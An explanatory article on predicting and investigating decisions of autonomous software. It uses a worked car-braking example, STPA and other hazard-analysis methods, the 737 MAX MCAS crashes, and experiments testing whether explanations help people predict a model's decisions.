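# How people predict and analyse the decisions of autonomous software before and after accidents

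## What predicting and analysing a program's decisions involves

A decision program is software that chooses actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driving systems, aircraft autopilots, programs that rank hospital patients by urgency, and agents built on language models, which carry out long computer tasks by calling other software. People who rely on these programs or are responsible for them have to predict what the programs will do and later explain what they did and why. Both tasks require much the same knowledge, but someone explaining a decision already knows how it turned out. People who know an outcome tend to judge it more foreseeable than it was, a tendency called hindsight bias.

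The program here means the whole chain from sensor input to action, including any learned model. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical case in which a medical program puts a patient in the wrong risk class because of how the code around its decision tree uses a programming interface. The tree itself is correct, so examining it alone would not reveal the error.

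### Who has to predict or explain, and what they can see

A user relies on the program. An operator supervises it while it runs and can step in. An auditor examines it before or during use, and an investigator examines it after an accident. How well any of them can predict or analyse the program's decisions depends heavily on what they can see.

| Role | Typical question | What the person can normally see |
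| --- | --- | --- |
| User | What will it do if I fall ill, or if it rains? | Its behaviour, and a manual |
| Operator | What is it about to do, and should I step in? | Displays and alarms, its behaviour, the surroundings |
| Auditor | Is it good enough for this use? | Documents and test results, sometimes the code |
| Investigator | What did it do, and why? | Records of the run, physical evidence, often the code |

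Designers decide much of what goes in the right-hand column. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard that grades the transparency of autonomous systems from 0 to 5, separately for each group of people with a stake in them. The IEEE, an association of engineers, has since ratified it, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). For the user of a robot, level 1 is a manual, level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 is a function that answers questions about what the robot would do in another situation. Levels 3 and 4 were beyond the state of the art in robotics in 2021. At the lowest level, certifying bodies get documents showing how the maker checked the system. At higher levels, they may need the source code, the materials to repeat the checks and, for a system that learns, the make-up and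 origin of its training data.

The draft has no separate group for operators, and its worked example of a hospital cleaning robot includes them among the users. This grouping omits operators' need to know what state the program is in now, which they cannot learn from a manual. Many programs have several operating modes and behave differently in each, so an operator who is wrong about the current mode will predict the next action wrongly, however well they know the manual. This false belief is called mode confusion.

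An investigator works mainly from the trace, the recorded sequence of the program's inputs, internal state and decisions. A language-model agent's trace is a transcript of its instructions, written reasoning, tool calls (requests to other software) and their results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to also record rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. Few traces are that detailed. On the IEEE scale for investigators, a robot can reach level 2 by logging time-stamped sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs, and it does not have to log the reasons for its high-level decisions until level 4.

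One person can hold several roles. The owner of a partly automated car who watches the road from the driver's seat is both its user and its operator. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) stress this overlap in *Interpretable to Whom?*, which has a longer list of roles around machine-learning systems. (Their "operator" is anyone who gives the system inputs and receives its outputs, a wider meaning than the one above.) A role also doesn't guarantee that the person holding it can see the whole program. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, point out that people usually lose sight of data once it crosses from one software component or organisation to another. An auditor with every document a hospital holds on its triage software may still know nothing about the outside service that produces one of the software's inputs.

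### Why knowing the rule is not enough

Suppose a car has a one-line braking rule. It brakes when the distance to the obstacle ahead falls below

v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the car's speed, t the delay before the brakes act, and a the deceleration they produce. The car covers v·t during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the threshold is 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m.

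An obstacle stands 25 m ahead, but the sensor reads 28 m. Because 28 m is more than 26.25 m, the car does not brake. Anyone who knows the rule and the true distance, but not the sensor reading, will predict that the car brakes.

The program applied the rule as written. The prediction was wrong because the person used the true distance and the program used the reported one. The same difference can affect any trace because logs, as Judson and colleagues observe, capture the world as the program perceived it. This car's trace would record the distance as 28 m, so an investigator would need evidence from outside the program, such as a measurement of the road or another vehicle's camera footage, to learn that the obstacle was at 25 m.

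A program's decision can depend as much on its internal state as on its current input. Suppose that, to keep stray reflections from triggering the brakes, the programmers require two consecutive readings below the threshold of 26.25 m. A reading of 26 m then leads to braking only if the previous reading was also below the threshold, so a person who sees only the current reading cannot predict whether the program will brake.

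Predicting the result of a decision also requires predicting how the environment will respond. On a wet road where the brakes produce only 4 m/s², the car needs 7.5 + 28.1 = 35.6 m to stop. If it starts to respond at 26.25 m, as the rule requires, it is still moving at about 8.7 m/s when it reaches the obstacle. Someone could therefore predict the decision correctly and still be wrong about the result. Each decision also changes the speed and distance from which the program makes its next one, so an error about the road soon leads to errors about later decisions.

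The figure of 6 m/s² is therefore partly an assumption about roads, and it belongs with the program's operating domain, the stated conditions (places, weather, tasks, inputs) in which the program is meant to work. The formula also rests on less obvious assumptions. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defines a safe distance between two moving cars, and the braking rule is the special case where the car in front stands still and the car behind holds its speed during the delay. A later introduction to the same model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), allows for any behaviour during the delay and so assumes the worst case, acceleration at the maximum rate. If the car in the example accelerated at 3 m/s² for that half second, it would need about 30.6 m to stop.

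A prediction therefore needs the rule, the input as the program receives it, the program's internal state, and the environment's response. Safety engineers use nearly the same division. In the *STPA Handbook*, a manual of hazard analysis, John Thomas divides a controller into a control algorithm, which selects actions, and a process model, which holds the controller's beliefs about what it controls. Feedback updates the process model, which can be wrong. He applies the scheme to people too, with the operator's mental model replacing the process model, so mode confusion and a sensor that reads 3 m too long are errors of the same type.

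To explain a decision, an investigator has to recover the same four things and also work out which of them made a difference. "The car did not brake because the sensor reported 28 m" is informative only if the car would have braked on a report of 25 m. The investigator can check this with a counterfactual query, which means asking the program itself, after the fact, what it would have decided if stated inputs had been different. In this example, it would have braked. One such answer is seldom enough because, as Judson and colleagues note, a single action can be consistent with a careful decision rule, a reckless one and a malicious one.

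The sensor may not be the only reason the car did not brake. If the programmers had added a 3 m margin for sensor error, the threshold would have been 29.25 m and the car would have braked on the reading of 28 m. If the car had hit the obstacle, the missing margin and the long reading would both be contributing factors, meaning conditions that helped cause the accident, whether or not they were the last event before it.

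### Rules that nobody wrote, and rules with chance in them

A programmer wrote the braking rule, and anyone with the source code can read it. Many decision programs instead get their rule from training, which adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. No line of the finished program states a threshold. An auditor can still run such a program to find out what it does on any particular input, but cannot be sure from a few inputs what it will do on the others. Someone who understands the braking formula knows the threshold at every speed, whereas if a learned program behaves correctly at 10 m/s and 20 m/s, that is only evidence about what it will do at 15 m/s, and weaker evidence about 15 m/s in snow.

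*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how well someone can predict a program's decisions from its behaviour alone. One of its examples is an imaginary medical program that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The program has correctly learned that A gives a good outcome in 60% of the patients seen so far and B in 40%. It must now treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one value. The paper gives two internal models that the program might have, both of which fit every observation so far. Under one model, A succeeds with 80% of the new patients and B with 20%. Under the other, A succeeds with 40% and B with 80%. The program will choose A if it has the first model and B if it has the second, and more observations of the earlier patients will never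 show which it has.

Their theorem gives the conditions under which an observer can do better. They call a program weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Roughly, prediction gets easier the more often the observer has already seen the new condition occur by itself. In the medical example, the observer can rule out neither treatment. The theorem generously assumes that the program is competent and picks the best option by its own model. But the limit applies only to people who have just the program's behaviour to go on, as users normally do. An auditor who can inspect the program's internals escapes the limit if they can understand what they find, which is hard with a large learned model.

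Chance also makes an agent's decisions harder to predict. A language model normally draws each piece of its output at random from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. Setting the temperature to zero should remove this randomness, but outputs still vary for reasons such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the server. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, and ran reasoning models at their default settings. To measure outcome consistency, they took the share p of runs in which the agent completed a task, computed (2p − 1)², and averaged over tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it,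 while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models on both GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, and τ-bench, a customer service simulation.

When a program can make different decisions on the same input, a prediction of what it will do should be a probability. An investigator who reruns it on the same input may not get the same decision, so the trace of the original run may be the only evidence of what happened.

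### One decision, a rate, or a failure nobody has listed

People who say they can predict a program may be claiming any of three abilities, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

People who say they can predict a program's decisions may mean that they can predict a single decision, such as whether a particular car will brake on a particular sensor reading. Experimenters test this with forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and must say what the program will decide. They also use counterfactual simulation, in which the person has seen one decision and must say what the program would decide if the input were changed.

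They may instead mean a rate. Suppose the errors of the car's sensor follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 2 m. When an obstacle is 25 m away, the reading will exceed 26.25 m about 27% of the time, and the car will fail to brake at that moment. An auditor could estimate that figure from a few hundred trials without seeing the rule, as long as the trials resemble the conditions the car operates in. The figure would be of little help to an operator, who has to know whether the car will brake in this particular encounter.

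Programs with the same failure rate can also fail in very different ways. Suppose one program always fails on the same 10 tasks in 100, while another has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any task. The first program's owner can remove those ten tasks from the operating domain. That isn't possible for the second program, though running each task several times and comparing the answers may help. Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy scores don't distinguish such programs, so they also asked each agent after each task how confident it was. Recent models' average confidence matches their average success rate better than earlier models' did. On τ-bench, confidence scores have also generally become better at separating the tasks an agent got right from those it got wrong. On GAIA they have not improved in this respect, and for some of the newest models they have become worse.

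The hardest kinds of failure to foresee are those nobody has listed. A sensor that overestimates distances is easy to list once someone has thought of it, but the list may not include a sensor that freezes and repeats its last reading, or a software update that switches one component from metres to feet. If neither occurred in the trials, the measured failure rate does not include them. Formal proof cannot solve this problem in general, because no procedure can verify every possible program.

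Engineers can partly remedy this by describing the dangerous state instead of its causes. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some environmental conditions. Thomas gives the example of a vehicle that does not keep a safe distance from obstacles. He warns against listing "brake failure" as a hazard, because it is only one possible cause of a hazard. In the braking example, the hazard is that the car is closer to the obstacle than its stopping distance and is not braking. A long reading, a frozen sensor and a wrong unit all lead to that state, and a second, independent sensor that checks for it could catch all three, including any that nobody thought of. Engineers cannot get a probability this way, because nobody has counted how often unlisted faults occur.

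## Working out before release how a program could cause harm

Once engineers have named the dangerous state, they can list the decisions that could do harm. They use two older methods, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis, mainly to find parts that could break. They use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, to find unsafe actions, whether or not anything has broken. This matters for software because it often causes harm while running exactly as its programmers wrote it.

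### Broken parts and unsafe actions

An analyst doing failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a system part by part, asking how each part could fail and what would follow. In the braking car, the distance sensor could freeze, and the program would miss an approaching obstacle. The analyst scores each failure to decide which to deal with first. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) score severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiply the three. A frozen sensor with scores of 5, 2 and 4 would get 40 out of a possible 125. (A high detectability score should mean that a fault is hard to detect. The paper prints this scale the other way round, so good monitoring would raise the risk score.) Because FMEA considers one cause at a time, it tends to miss harm that occurs only when two faults combine.

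A fault tree shows how failures can combine to cause harm. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts from the harmful event, works back to its possible causes, and joins them with AND and OR. Suppose a car has two distance sensors and its computer applies the brakes if either reports a short distance. The car fails to brake if the brakes fail OR the computer fails OR (sensor A fails AND sensor B fails). If each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a trip and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. If fog can blind both sensors at once, the actual chance is much higher.

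Neither method easily handles the wet road in the earlier example, where the car hits the obstacle although every part works as designed. An analyst can enter "wrong output" as a software failure, as Sulaman and colleagues do with false braking. But the analyst must already know which outputs would be wrong in which circumstances, and working that out is most of the difficulty.

### STPA on the braking program

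STPA has four steps. The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the braking car, the losses are death or injury and damage to vehicles. Two hazards will do for the example:

- H1: the car is closer to an obstacle than its stopping distance and is not braking.
- H2: the car is slowing more sharply than the vehicle behind can match.

The analysts turn each hazard into a constraint that the design must satisfy, such as "the car must be braking whenever an obstacle is within its stopping distance". They also write down the operating domain, which in this example is dry roads and speeds up to 15 m/s.

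They then draw the control structure, a diagram of everything that gives commands, what it commands, and what feedback it gets. The braking program commands the brakes and gets distance and speed from sensors. The driver can switch the program off or press the pedal, and gets information from the dashboard and the view ahead. The diagram also includes the maker's engineers, because they send software updates and receive fault reports.

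Analysts have to choose how finely to divide the program. *UniSTPA* (2025) argues against drawing a driving system that runs from camera to steering as one black box, and models its modules and the stages of its development separately. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that DeepSTPA, its finer-grained version of STPA, finds more hazards than ordinary STPA but takes longer and is more complex. A reasonable compromise is to start with a coarse diagram and divide a box only when its unsafe actions have causes that the diagram cannot show.

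In the third step, the analysts ask how it could be unsafe to give each command, not to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. The table shows this for one command from the program and one from the driver.

| How the action is unsafe | Program: full braking | Driver: switching the program off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | Does not brake when an obstacle is within the stopping distance (H1) | Leaves the program on when the road turns icy, outside the operating domain, and relies on it to stop the car (H1) |
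| Given | Brakes for a stray reflection with a vehicle close behind (H2) | Switches it off near an obstacle without pressing the pedal (H1) |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Brakes 0.1 s after the car passes the 26.25 m threshold (H1) | Switches it off only after several seconds of false braking (H2) |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Releases the brakes after 2 s, with the car still moving at 3 m/s (H1); keeps braking after the obstacle has gone, with a vehicle close behind (H2) | Not applicable: the switch acts at once |

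Each entry needs a context, because few commands are unsafe in every situation. Training slides from IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology, use the example of a chemical reactor whose computer can close the cooling-water valve. That command is dangerous while the catalyst valve is open, so the entry "computer closes water valve" would be too vague without that condition. Analysts also have to consider how strong an action is. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Its list for a drone includes turning away from an obstacle too weakly, as well as the usual failures to avoid one.

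The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. For "does not brake when an obstacle is within the stopping distance", the analyst checks each part of the control loop. The sensor might overstate the distance, or the program might have a correct reading but wait too long to brake on a wet road. The analyst also looks for cases where the program commands braking in time but the car does not slow, perhaps because the message arrives late or the brakes have overheated.

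The late-braking entry has a less obvious cause. As a precaution against false braking (H2), the program waits for a second short reading before it brakes. If the sensor takes ten readings per second, this wait adds 0.1 s, during which the car travels 1.5 m, and it reaches the obstacle at about 4.2 m/s. The precaution has therefore caused H1 even though no component has failed. Raising the threshold by 1.5 m, to 27.75 m, corrects this.

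Beginners often get stuck at the scenario-building step of STPA, and reviewers find it hard to tell whether the scenarios are complete. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a fixed structure for writing them, partly to make gaps visible. CAST is the counterpart to STPA for use after accidents.

### How much the methods find

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared all three methods in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group applied each method once, each time to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The researchers counted the software safety requirements that the groups wrote, rather than hazards.

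| Method | Share of requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault trees | 0.23 | 0.30 | 88 min |
| FMEA | 0.33 | 0.60 | 94 min |
| STPA | 0.44 | 0.70 | 116 min |

The paper calls the first column recall, but its three values add up to 1. Either no two methods produced the same requirement or the total counts duplicates, so the column seems to show each method's share of the combined total. It cannot show how many requirements all three methods missed. STPA also took longer, so its lead over FMEA shrinks to about 10% when measured per hour of work, though its lead over fault trees remains large.

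Other comparisons reached different conclusions. In *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, Sulaman and colleagues analysed a car's automatic braking system and identified 14 inadequate commands or events in the first step of STPA. They later applied FMEA to the same system and concluded that the two methods gave similar results. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, in which engineers list a system's functions and consider the effect of losing or corrupting each one.

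The case for using STPA on software therefore rests more on the type of problem it looks for than on the number it finds. Unlike fault trees, STPA gives no probabilities, so a team that has to show that a failure is rare enough will still need a fault tree or something like it.

### Recent uses on AI systems

Much recent work on AI applies STPA to the people and software around a model as well as to the model itself. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) treats data scientists as controllers and examines what could go wrong when they modify language models that call other software. The researchers used language models to work through a checklist of unsafe actions and found the models effective at exploring problems systematically.

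*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to write safety analyses, because such a tool can itself cause harm. The controllers in its diagram include the model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call. The hazards it identifies include a model call that nobody logs, a report emailed with unresolved validation errors, and a tampered system description that influences the result. From these and other hazards, the paper derives 21 principles for the analyses the tool writes and 8 for the surrounding system, each linked to the point in the code that enforces it.

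*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to a much larger system, the development and oversight of the most capable AI models. One of its constraints is that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. The requirement is sensible, but nobody can check it without a good measurement of those capabilities, so it mostly shows that developing such a measurement is the next step.

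All these studies produced lists of hazards and requirements. To learn how complete such a list is, someone would have to compare it with the system's later failures.

### The 737 MAX: a wrong prediction about pilots

Boeing analysed the hazard that later contributed to the two crashes of its 737 MAX. The aircraft had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle-of-attack reading from one sensor was high. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

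Boeing's assessment included the hazard of MCAS moving the stabiliser when it should not, and rated it "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating depended on how Boeing assumed pilots would respond. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, hold the nose up with the control column, and promptly move the stabiliser back to remove the extra force on the column. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it, which includes cutting power to the stabiliser's motor. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), Boeing followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that pilots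 would respond within 3 seconds.

Boeing tested pilots' reactions to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots therefore saw the trim wheel turn and felt the column grow heavy, but got none of the other warnings a faulty sensor would cause. During development, Boeing raised the limit on each MCAS movement from 0.6° to 2.5°. The NTSB notes that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after a revision in March 2016, whereas KNKT found that the simulator tests of unwanted activation never reached 2.5°. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single activation, because they expected pilots to trim out each movement.

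On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20° higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on during take-off and stayed on. The instruments on the two sides showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps for the last time, the MCAS software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain kept countering it, then handed over to the first officer, who did not trim enough. The force on the column reached 103 lb, above the regulatory limit of 75 lb, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

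The captain had pulled back on the column less than 2 seconds after the first activation, so that part of the prediction was right. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight and landed safely. They also pulled back within 2 to 3 seconds, but then needed 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations to work out that they should cut power to the motor, even with a third pilot in the cockpit who pointed out that the aircraft was diving.

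After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the effects of a faulty sensor and directed pilots to the runaway stabiliser procedure. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced the same combination of warnings on 10 March 2019. The flight data suggest that they cut power to the stabiliser trim motor, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling back on the control column. The data are consistent with the power being back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated once more, and all 157 people on board died.

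The older methods could have exposed the dependence on a single sensor, as KNKT says of FMEA. But the assumption that pilots would cope had lowered the rating to "major", and at that level Boeing did not have to do an FMEA or a fault tree, which would have shown how much depended on the pilots.

KNKT uses rough arithmetic to show why the rating mattered. A failure rated major may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but one rated hazardous only once in 10 million. KNKT estimated one sensor failure in a million hours for the 737 MAX, which is acceptable for a major failure but ten times too frequent for a hazardous one. That estimate is weak because it is based on a single failure. Across the 737 fleet, Boeing counted 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly from faults in these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one in 10 million. KNKT's stronger argument is that a hazardous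 failure should not depend on a single sensor.

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to make Boeing and other manufacturers of large transport aircraft revisit each case where they had assumed that pilots would respond to a failure immediately and correctly. The manufacturers would have to consider every alert that might accompany the failure, and change designs, procedures or training where needed. The NTSB also asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators, to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules, and to set standards for cockpit tools that show pilots which action comes first, then require those tools.

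The NTSB's comments of March 2022, quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, state that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered by following the procedures that existed at the time. This is compatible with the criticism of Boeing, because a safety assessment has to estimate how many ordinary crews will recover in time with all the alarms going, not just whether recovery is possible. Three crews in these reports met the fault, and one of them landed.

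An STPA of MCAS would have included the pilots in its diagram as controllers with their own beliefs and feedback. An analyst who traced an unwanted MCAS command back to a high sensor reading would have had good reason to ask what else that reading would trigger. But an STPA can contain the same unverified assumptions as any other document, such as "the pilot responds within 3 seconds", and only a realistic test can show whether they are true.

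### Recognising a weak analysis

Reviewers should first look at every place where the analysis relies on a person to prevent the loss. They need to know how long the person has to act, who took part in the test, and whether the test included the cause of the failure and all its side effects. The time available is often easy to calculate. Suppose the analysis of the braking car claims that the driver will brake if the program doesn't. The driver can notice the omission only at 26.25 m, and full braking from 15 m/s takes 18.75 m. That leaves 7.5 m, or half a second, to notice and react, which is too little for the driver to count as a safeguard. The choice of test participants also matters because, as KNKT points out, test pilots usually have exceptional skill and know more about the aircraft's design than ordinary pilots do.

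Hazards copied from a template are easy to spot because they would fit another product equally well. The *STPA Handbook* gives general examples of losses, such as loss of life and loss of customer satisfaction, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) supplies a language model with losses and hazards from the handbook as examples. Starting from examples is reasonable, but the finished entries should contain contexts and numbers specific to the program being analysed. Reviewers should also query cells marked "not applicable". *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) uses that entry in its table for a braking command that lasts too long or stops too soon. The table concerns psychological safety, but in an analysis of collisions the same entry would be a mistake, because a car can release its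 brakes before it has stopped.

Nobody can check an analysis's claims about timing unless it states the operating domain. The 26.25 m threshold, for example, is early enough at 15 m/s only on a dry road. A reviewer should send back any analysis that lists "brakes too late" without a speed or a road surface.

The figures in the analysis also have to match the software the maker is about to release. After Boeing raised the MCAS limit to 2.5°, it reviewed its hazard assessment but did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, and KNKT concluded that the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change.

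## Testing whether people can predict a program's decisions

A safeguard that relies on a person usually assumes the person can tell what the program is about to do. Experimenters can test that assumption by showing people inputs, asking what the program will decide, and counting how often they are right.

In forward simulation, participants predict a program's decision from its input, which resembles an operator's job of anticipating the next action. In counterfactual simulation, participants see one decision and then predict what the program would decide if the input were changed. This is closer to the job of an investigator, or of a user who wants to know what would have got a loan approved.

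### Running and scoring the test

Most experiments also ask whether an explanation helps. Participants typically study some examples of the program's decisions, and one group sees explanations with them. A control group studies the same examples without explanations. Both groups then predict decisions on new inputs without being told whether they were right. The measure is

gain = prediction accuracy with the explanation − prediction accuracy without it

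Without the control group, nobody could tell whether the participants learned from the explanations or the examples, or already knew enough to guess well.

Suppose a program decides loan applications, and a participant correctly predicts 80 of its 100 decisions. But the program approved 75 of the 100, so always guessing "approve" would have scored 75. The total also doesn't show which decisions the participant got wrong, as the table illustrates for two people who both scored 80.

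| Predictor | Approvals right (of 75) | Refusals right (of 25) | Total right | Average of the two rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "approve" | 75 | 0 | 75 | 50% |
| Participant A | 74 | 6 | 80 | 61% |
| Participant B | 60 | 20 | 80 | 80% |

Participant A missed 19 of the 25 refusals and has learned little more than that the program usually approves. The average in the last column shows this because always giving the same answer scores 50% on it, whatever the mix of decisions. Testing people on equal numbers of approvals and refusals would also show it.

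Suppose a group with explanations averages 80 correct out of 100 and the control group averages 76, a gain of 4 points. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) divide the gain by the largest gain possible, which here gives 4/24, or 17%. This makes easy and hard tests more comparable, but the figure becomes unstable when the control group is nearly perfect, because the divisor is tiny.

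Experiments need many participants to detect small improvements. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, calculated that 50 people per group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points. The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a 4-point difference would take about 230 per group. Testing the same people twice, first without explanations and then with them, requires fewer participants, but some of the improvement may come from practice.

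Randomness in the program also limits the score. If a program approves an applicant in four runs out of five, the best prediction is "approve", which will be right only 80% of the time. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for the language model Qwen3-32B by running it repeatedly. Explanations produced 36% of the possible improvement, while always predicting the model's most likely answer would have produced 78%. Randomness therefore accounted for about a third of the gap between 36% and a perfect score.

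### Choosing the inputs

A poor choice of inputs can make people look better at predicting a program than they are. If the loan program agrees with an experienced loan officer on 90 applications out of 100, the officer can score 90 by judging each application on its merits and ignoring the program. To avoid this, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) recommends including extra cases that the program gets wrong.

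In counterfactual simulation, people predict what a program would decide if its input were different. Someone who always repeats the original decision, without considering the change, will score 70 out of 100 if 70 of the 100 changes leave the decision as it was. The test therefore needs changes that alter the decision alongside equally plausible changes that do not.

When a program behaves partly at random, the experimenter must first define what counts as a changed decision. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, sampled 30 answers to each version of a prompt. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function with inputs named "max" and "min". It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". They counted a change to the prompt as having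 an effect if it moved the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moved the rate by 15 or less, and they left out the cases in between. They also excluded changes that altered several things at once, and behaviour that shifted for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a slight rewording.

A test can also change the input too little or too much. Mayne and colleagues criticise tests that vary one feature at a time, because these cannot show whether an explanation captures how features work together. But if the change is too large, the explanation may not cover the new case. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, with the explanation that the hummingbird weighs 2 g and the pea 1 g. This isn't enough to predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill,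 because it doesn't include the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight. To avoid both problems, Mayne and colleagues used pairs of real records, such as those of two heart patients, that differed in at most two features.

Finally, the explanation must not reveal the decision that participants are asked to predict. If the explanation is "Refused because income is too low", participants can predict correctly without understanding how the program decides.

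### What people could predict

Early studies found that explanations helped less than their designers had hoped. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five kinds of explanation and found clear benefits in only a few cases. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones had helped. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), people predicted a model's estimates of apartment prices better when the model had few inputs and they could see its workings, but seeing the workings made them worse at noticing its large mistakes.

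One possible reason for such results is that many explanations are inaccurate. Baer and colleagues tested this by varying how accurate the explanations were. They showed 200 people graphs of a randomly wandering line and asked whether an AI would put each graph in class A or class B. The AI was simulated, so the researchers knew its exact rule. Class A graphs had an added peak and class B graphs had an added valley, hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap (coloured shading) was meant to mark the part of the line that decided the class. In one group it marked exactly the right stretch, and in the other three it was shifted so that it overlapped the right stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted 20 without it. Half the graphs belonged to each class, so guessing would score 50% on average.

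| Overlap with the right stretch | Participants | Mean accuracy | Participants who could name the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People were clearly less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The experiment could not show whether the smaller drop at 85% was real. With a perfect heatmap, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 graphs right, while many of the others scored close to chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right.

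An accurate explanation was therefore not enough for many participants, who also had to work out how to use it. When asked what pattern the AI used, some described only the coloured area and not the line beneath it. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. In the 55% group, which did barely better than guessing, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Every group had a heatmap, so the study did not measure how much a heatmap helps compared with no explanation.

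The form of the explanation matters too, and the best form depends on the program. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had 340 people predict how a small neural network would classify either wines or mushrooms. Some participants saw rules as a decision tree, which they followed from one threshold to the next. Others saw weights, which they multiplied by each property's value and then added up, and a third group saw a mixture. Both kinds of explanation were approximations that matched the network on 90% of the test cases, so a person who applied one perfectly would have scored 90%.

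On mushrooms, people who could see the rules predicted 78.7% of decisions correctly, against 65.6% for people who could see the weights. When the researchers hid the explanations on some trials, accuracy in the rules group fell to 63.9% on both mushrooms and wine, while people who had learned the weights for wine still scored 72.3%. Because the same people had studied the rules on other trials, comparing trials with and without the rules measures how well people remembered them, not how much the rules improved their predictions. That is useful to know when choosing an explanation for operators, who seldom have time to consult a diagram.

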